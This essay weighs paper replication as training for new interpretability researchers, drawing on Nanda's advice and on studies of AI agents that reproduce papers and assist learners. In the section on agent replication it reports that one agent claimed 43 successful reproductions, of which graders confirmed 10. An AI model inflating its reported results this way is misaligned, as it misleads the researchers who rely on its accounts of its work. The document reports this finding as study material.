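Research on worked examples, which are problems shown with their full solutions, complicates the case for learning by replication. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (Sweller and Cooper, 1985), some students studied worked solutions while others solved the same kinds of problems themselves. The students who studied solutions later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies and found an average benefit of about half a standard deviation, which is considerable for a teaching method.

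A paper with released code is something like a worked example, so these results suggest that starting from one is better than struggling alone with an open problem. They also support Olsson's habit of reading other people's code. But in Sweller and Cooper's experiments, worked examples gave an advantage only on problems with the same structure. If research works the same way, someone who replicates a probing paper should get better at probing, but may not get better at deciding whether probing is the right method for the next question.

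The closest match to Nanda's advice is a master's-level course at the University of Amsterdam on fairness, transparency and related topics in AI. Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Groups of students reproduced algorithms from papers at leading AI conferences and wrote reports. In the second year the teachers encouraged them to enter a public reproducibility challenge, and a journal accepted nine of their reports, which shows that students can produce publishable replications within a taught course. But the teachers had no comparison group and did not test whether the students later chose better research problems.

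Nanda's impressive record as a mentor is weak evidence for replication, because he selected his mentees carefully. In his 2025 call for applicants, he said that seven former mentees were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and that everyone in his recent cohorts had published a paper at a top conference. That year he planned to choose about 32 applicants by their work on a research problem, then about eight of those, largely by their performance in a two-week research sprint. The eight would get a stipend, a partner and an hour and a half of his time each week for 12 weeks. Such carefully chosen mentees would probably have done well with many kinds of first project, and someone working alone from his guide has none of that support.

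## When does replication teach too little, and what does AI change?

Newcomers who work alone have to notice for themselves what a replication leaves out. The largest gap is practice in choosing a question.

### Somebody else's question

Replicating a paper gives a researcher both a question and a plan. Nanda finds that people new to interpretability feel they should always have a plan, and that they struggle during the long stretches of a project when they don't know what is going on. Following a paper's method gives them little practice at working through such stretches.

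One of Nanda's answers is to extend the paper, but his default extension, rerunning the experiment on another model, leaves the newcomer little to choose. The exploratory mini-projects involve more choice, because the newcomer starts from something odd, aims to make a new plot every few minutes, and can switch problems after two or three approaches fail. Nanda also suggests writing down every idle question along the way, to build a list of possible projects.

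In either kind of project, newcomers can tell within a day or two whether they are learning, but they need a mentor or readers to tell them whether the question was worth asking. Nanda accepts this limitation for the first couple of months and leaves practice at generating ideas for later. It becomes serious for someone still only replicating papers after a year.

### When the paper is wrong

Nanda's impression, which is not based on a count, is that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers were not sceptical enough. He most often dismisses a paper because the authors never tested a simple, boring explanation that he can see for their results.

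One of Nanda's examples is a method for making a model forget selected knowledge. Its inventors believed it worked by finding a meaningful direction in the model's activations. Other researchers later showed that a random direction worked just as well, because any large enough vector disrupted the model. Someone who replicated only the main result would have got the published number and believed the wrong explanation. Also trying a random vector of the same length would have exposed the flaw and taught them a check that applies to almost any steering experiment.

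It is harder to learn from a replication that doesn't match the published result. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reproduce one result from each of 100 recent machine learning papers. In 76 of 400 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but did not match the published number. The researchers could not tell how many of these misses came from the agent's mistakes rather than random variation or different hardware. For seven of the papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper. A beginner is even less likely to find the cause, so it helps to set a time limit of a few days and to choose a paper that somebody else has already reproduced.

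### Outdated lines of research

Interpretability has fads, according to Nanda. A line of research is popular for a year or so, makes some progress, runs into its limits, and most people move on. Newcomers who are catching up on the literature may not realise this. In 2025 he named three:

- **Toy algorithmic models.** Researchers train a small network on an artificial task, such as addition on a clock face, and work out how it does it. Nanda, who did some of this work himself, no longer recommends it. He thinks the field has learned that such networks are sometimes understandable, and doubts that more detailed findings will carry over to real models.
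- **Circuit-finding.** Researchers use methods such as activation patching to pick out the small set of a model's parts that carries out one task. Nanda says that finding a circuit is no longer enough for a new contribution, which should use the circuit to reveal something less obvious about the model.
- **Incremental sparse autoencoder papers.** These make small improvements to the tool or apply it to one more task. Nanda still recommends using sparse autoencoders, especially when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but thinks that minor variations now teach the field little.

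Summarizing his 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda, Wiblin calls sparse autoencoders the field's biggest bet and says they have not lived up to early expectations. Nanda describes a wider change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer models towards work it can test on measurable tasks related to safety.

Othello-GPT, a small network trained on random games, arguably belongs with the toy models, so Nanda might not choose his own best-known replication project today. But he deliberately puts his warning about fads after the mini-projects, because novelty matters little in work that a newcomer will throw away. The techniques also stay useful longer than the topics. He still considers activation patching essential, although he thinks researchers have found enough circuits with it. Rebuilding old work is risky mainly for people who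 want to publish the extension, who should check for later papers before spending more than a few days on it.

### Slow experiments, arguments and large codebases

Nanda sees quick experiments as one of interpretability's big advantages over other kinds of machine learning. When researchers have to train large models, a replication can take eight months, as Rahtz's did. They can shorten it by training on less data or testing the code on a small model first. Salunkhe and colleagues similarly chose, for each paper, the experiment that needed the least computing while still supporting the main claim. Even so, the agents reproduced a result in only 1 of 48 attempts on the papers that needed the most computing, and they used just 6% of the computing time available. The researchers suspect that these papers are also more complicated. If so, more computing time would not make them suitable for beginners.

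The advice fits conceptual and governance research least well. Someone who asks whether a proposed law would work, or whether an argument about future AI is sound, usually has no experiment to rerun or result to match. They can instead reconstruct a published argument and look for its weakest premise, or redo a forecast from the same data. These are good exercises, but the feedback is other people's opinions, which are slower to get and less reliable than a test result.

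Replications build some of the machine learning knowledge that industry engineering jobs need, but they give less practice at working on shared code. A newcomer writes a mini-project alone, often in a notebook, and may never open it again, while an engineer at a large company has to read, change, test and maintain code that many other people depend on. Contributing to an established open-source library would be closer practice for that work.

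### AI agents that replicate papers

All of this assumes that a person does the replicating. In April 2025, OpenAI researchers published *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether AI agents could do it instead. They gave agents 20 papers from a leading conference and asked them to write all the code themselves, without looking at the original code. They worked with the original authors to split the papers into 8,316 requirements that an attempt could pass or fail, and a language model graded the attempts. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%.

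The team also asked people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs to attempt some of the papers. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for OpenAI's o1 model. Strong researchers got less than halfway through a full replication in that time, which supports Nanda's advice that beginners should replicate one key result rather than the whole paper.

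The AI scores are now out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that a test run once shows only what the models of that time could do, and it reports finding no later results for PaperBench. Researchers did repeat another test, which uses machine learning competitions, and the top score rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026.

Salunkhe and colleagues' results from September 2026 are more recent. They sorted their 100 papers by what the authors had released:

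| Released by the authors | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model first | 27% |
| No code | Write the code from the paper | 15% |

The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest models would probably do better than the ones tested. A human replicator can still learn from the agents' mistakes. The most common was to rewrite the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild something usually checked it first. The agents' reports were also unreliable. One agent claimed 43 successful reproductions, of which the graders confirmed 10. A newcomer who hands a replication to an agent therefore still has to be able to check it.

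In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used replication to teach an AI system, for much the same reason Nanda recommends it to people. A paper leaves out many details, so whoever repeats the work has to form guesses and test them. The researchers hid a figure from each paper and gave the agent an hour and a fraction of one GPU to recreate it, which often meant designing a smaller experiment that still tested the claim fairly. After training on 242 of these tasks, their agent, Faraday, beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from scientific papers outside its training set, while using GPT-5.5 to write its code. Practicing replication therefore made the agent better at replicating work in new subjects. This result isn't evidence that people learn the same way, and Faraday never had to choose what to study.

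People now use agents to check papers in bulk. In the summer of 2026, a public challenge, described in ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), invited anyone to pick a paper from that year's conference, point a coding agent at it and publish a log of what happened. According to Abid's summary, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266, and found a false or disputed claim in 23%. Participants averaged about five or six logs each, or one every three or four days, which is roughly the pace of Nanda's mini-projects. But the totals only count papers checked, and someone who pointed an agent at a paper may have learned very little.

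In interpretability, *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) built agents that examine a study's code and data as well as its text. The agents found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) had agents repeat six published circuit analyses and found that apparent agreement with the human explanations could be misleading. A newcomer who compares their own answer with the published one should be careful too, since a match doesn't prove that either is right.

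These agents reduce the value of a finished replication more than the value of doing one. Efficient implementations impressed the organisations Mukobi spoke to, but they are weaker evidence of a candidate's skill now that an agent could have written them. Newcomers may also lose some small research tasks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a researcher who used to ask a student to run something short to see whether an idea was worth pursuing, and now gives that task to Claude Code, a coding agent.

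### Learning with an AI assistant

Nanda distinguishes between writing code to learn and writing code to get a result. When learners work through a tutorial or a new library, he wants them to try writing the code themselves and to use AI only as a tutor, without copying and pasting. For research code, he thinks it is a mistake not to make AI a core part of the work. He saw his MATS mentees improve a lot over six months and attributes a good part of that to better AI tools. But if AI mostly wrote a key experiment, he recommends rewriting it by hand before publishing, in case it contains a bug.

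*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) supports the first half of this advice. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library none of them had used, and randomly gave half of them a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The chatbot group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The chatbot group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

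This is a problem for anyone who replicates papers with AI, because debugging is one of the main things a replication teaches. But the results depended heavily on how people used the chatbot:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
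| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people who used the chatbot as Nanda recommends, only to explain concepts, did about as well as those without it. The two highest scorers broke his rule against copying code, but asked the chatbot about it afterwards. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so better programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people remembered later. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, but a better one would not necessarily help people learn. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, because they spend less time thinking about what to ask.

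*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews other trials with mixed results. In one with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were mainly among participants who asked for explanations. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

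Nanda's distinction is therefore sound, but mini-projects fall on both sides of it, because they are meant for learning and yet he encourages newcomers to use AI heavily in them. This makes sense for newcomers who already know the tools and want to practise choosing and interpreting experiments. In a first probing project, it would be safer to write the probe and its checks by hand and leave the plotting to AI. In 2025, Nanda himself preferred an AI code editor to Claude Code because the editor made it easier to read what the AI had written.

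Nanda expected his advice on AI tools to go out of date quickly, but he does not appear to have replaced it. In December 2025 he updated his guide, *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, with links to his posts on pragmatic interpretability. As of late October 2026, his seven latest posts on the same forum were about research and hiring, and none was a new guide for beginners.

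### Is research taste still worth building?

If agents can write the code, the remaining reason to practise research is to learn what to do with it. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), two of the researchers who built PaperBench, have since tested whether AI can do part of that too. *TasteVal* sets eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model, each with a numerical score to improve. The tested model could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and took the best expert attempt on each as the standard.

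Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts. At that rate, the model would need about 17 hours on a GPU to reach a score that took an expert 40. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but all of it is above the human level. An average attempt by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The models' rapid improvement is a strong argument against spending years learning to choose experiments. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, far faster than a person's taste improves. The quality of their final results has grown more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

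One argument for building research taste is that Jaffe and Sherburn tested only part of it. They count picking problems worth solving as part of taste, but they supplied the problems themselves, along with a clean score that real research rarely has. On four of the problems, they hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. Still, the drop suggests that part of the models' advantage depends on somebody else deciding what counts as progress.

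The models' lack of original ideas is a weaker argument. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a truly new component, but they found none among the human submissions either. Eight percent of the experts' submissions made an important change to an existing method, and the rest combined or tuned known methods.

But the models were weak at one skill that matters for replication, judging whether a result is real. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much a score changed when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. Salunkhe and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that their researchers increasingly let agents run the experiments but still decide for themselves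 which results to trust.

Future models may well learn to repeat their experiments, and nobody knows how long people will remain better at choosing problems. For now, newcomers have more reason to practise asking good questions and doubting results than to practise finding the most efficient way to raise a known score. Replication mostly helps them practise doubting results, provided they run the experiment more than once.
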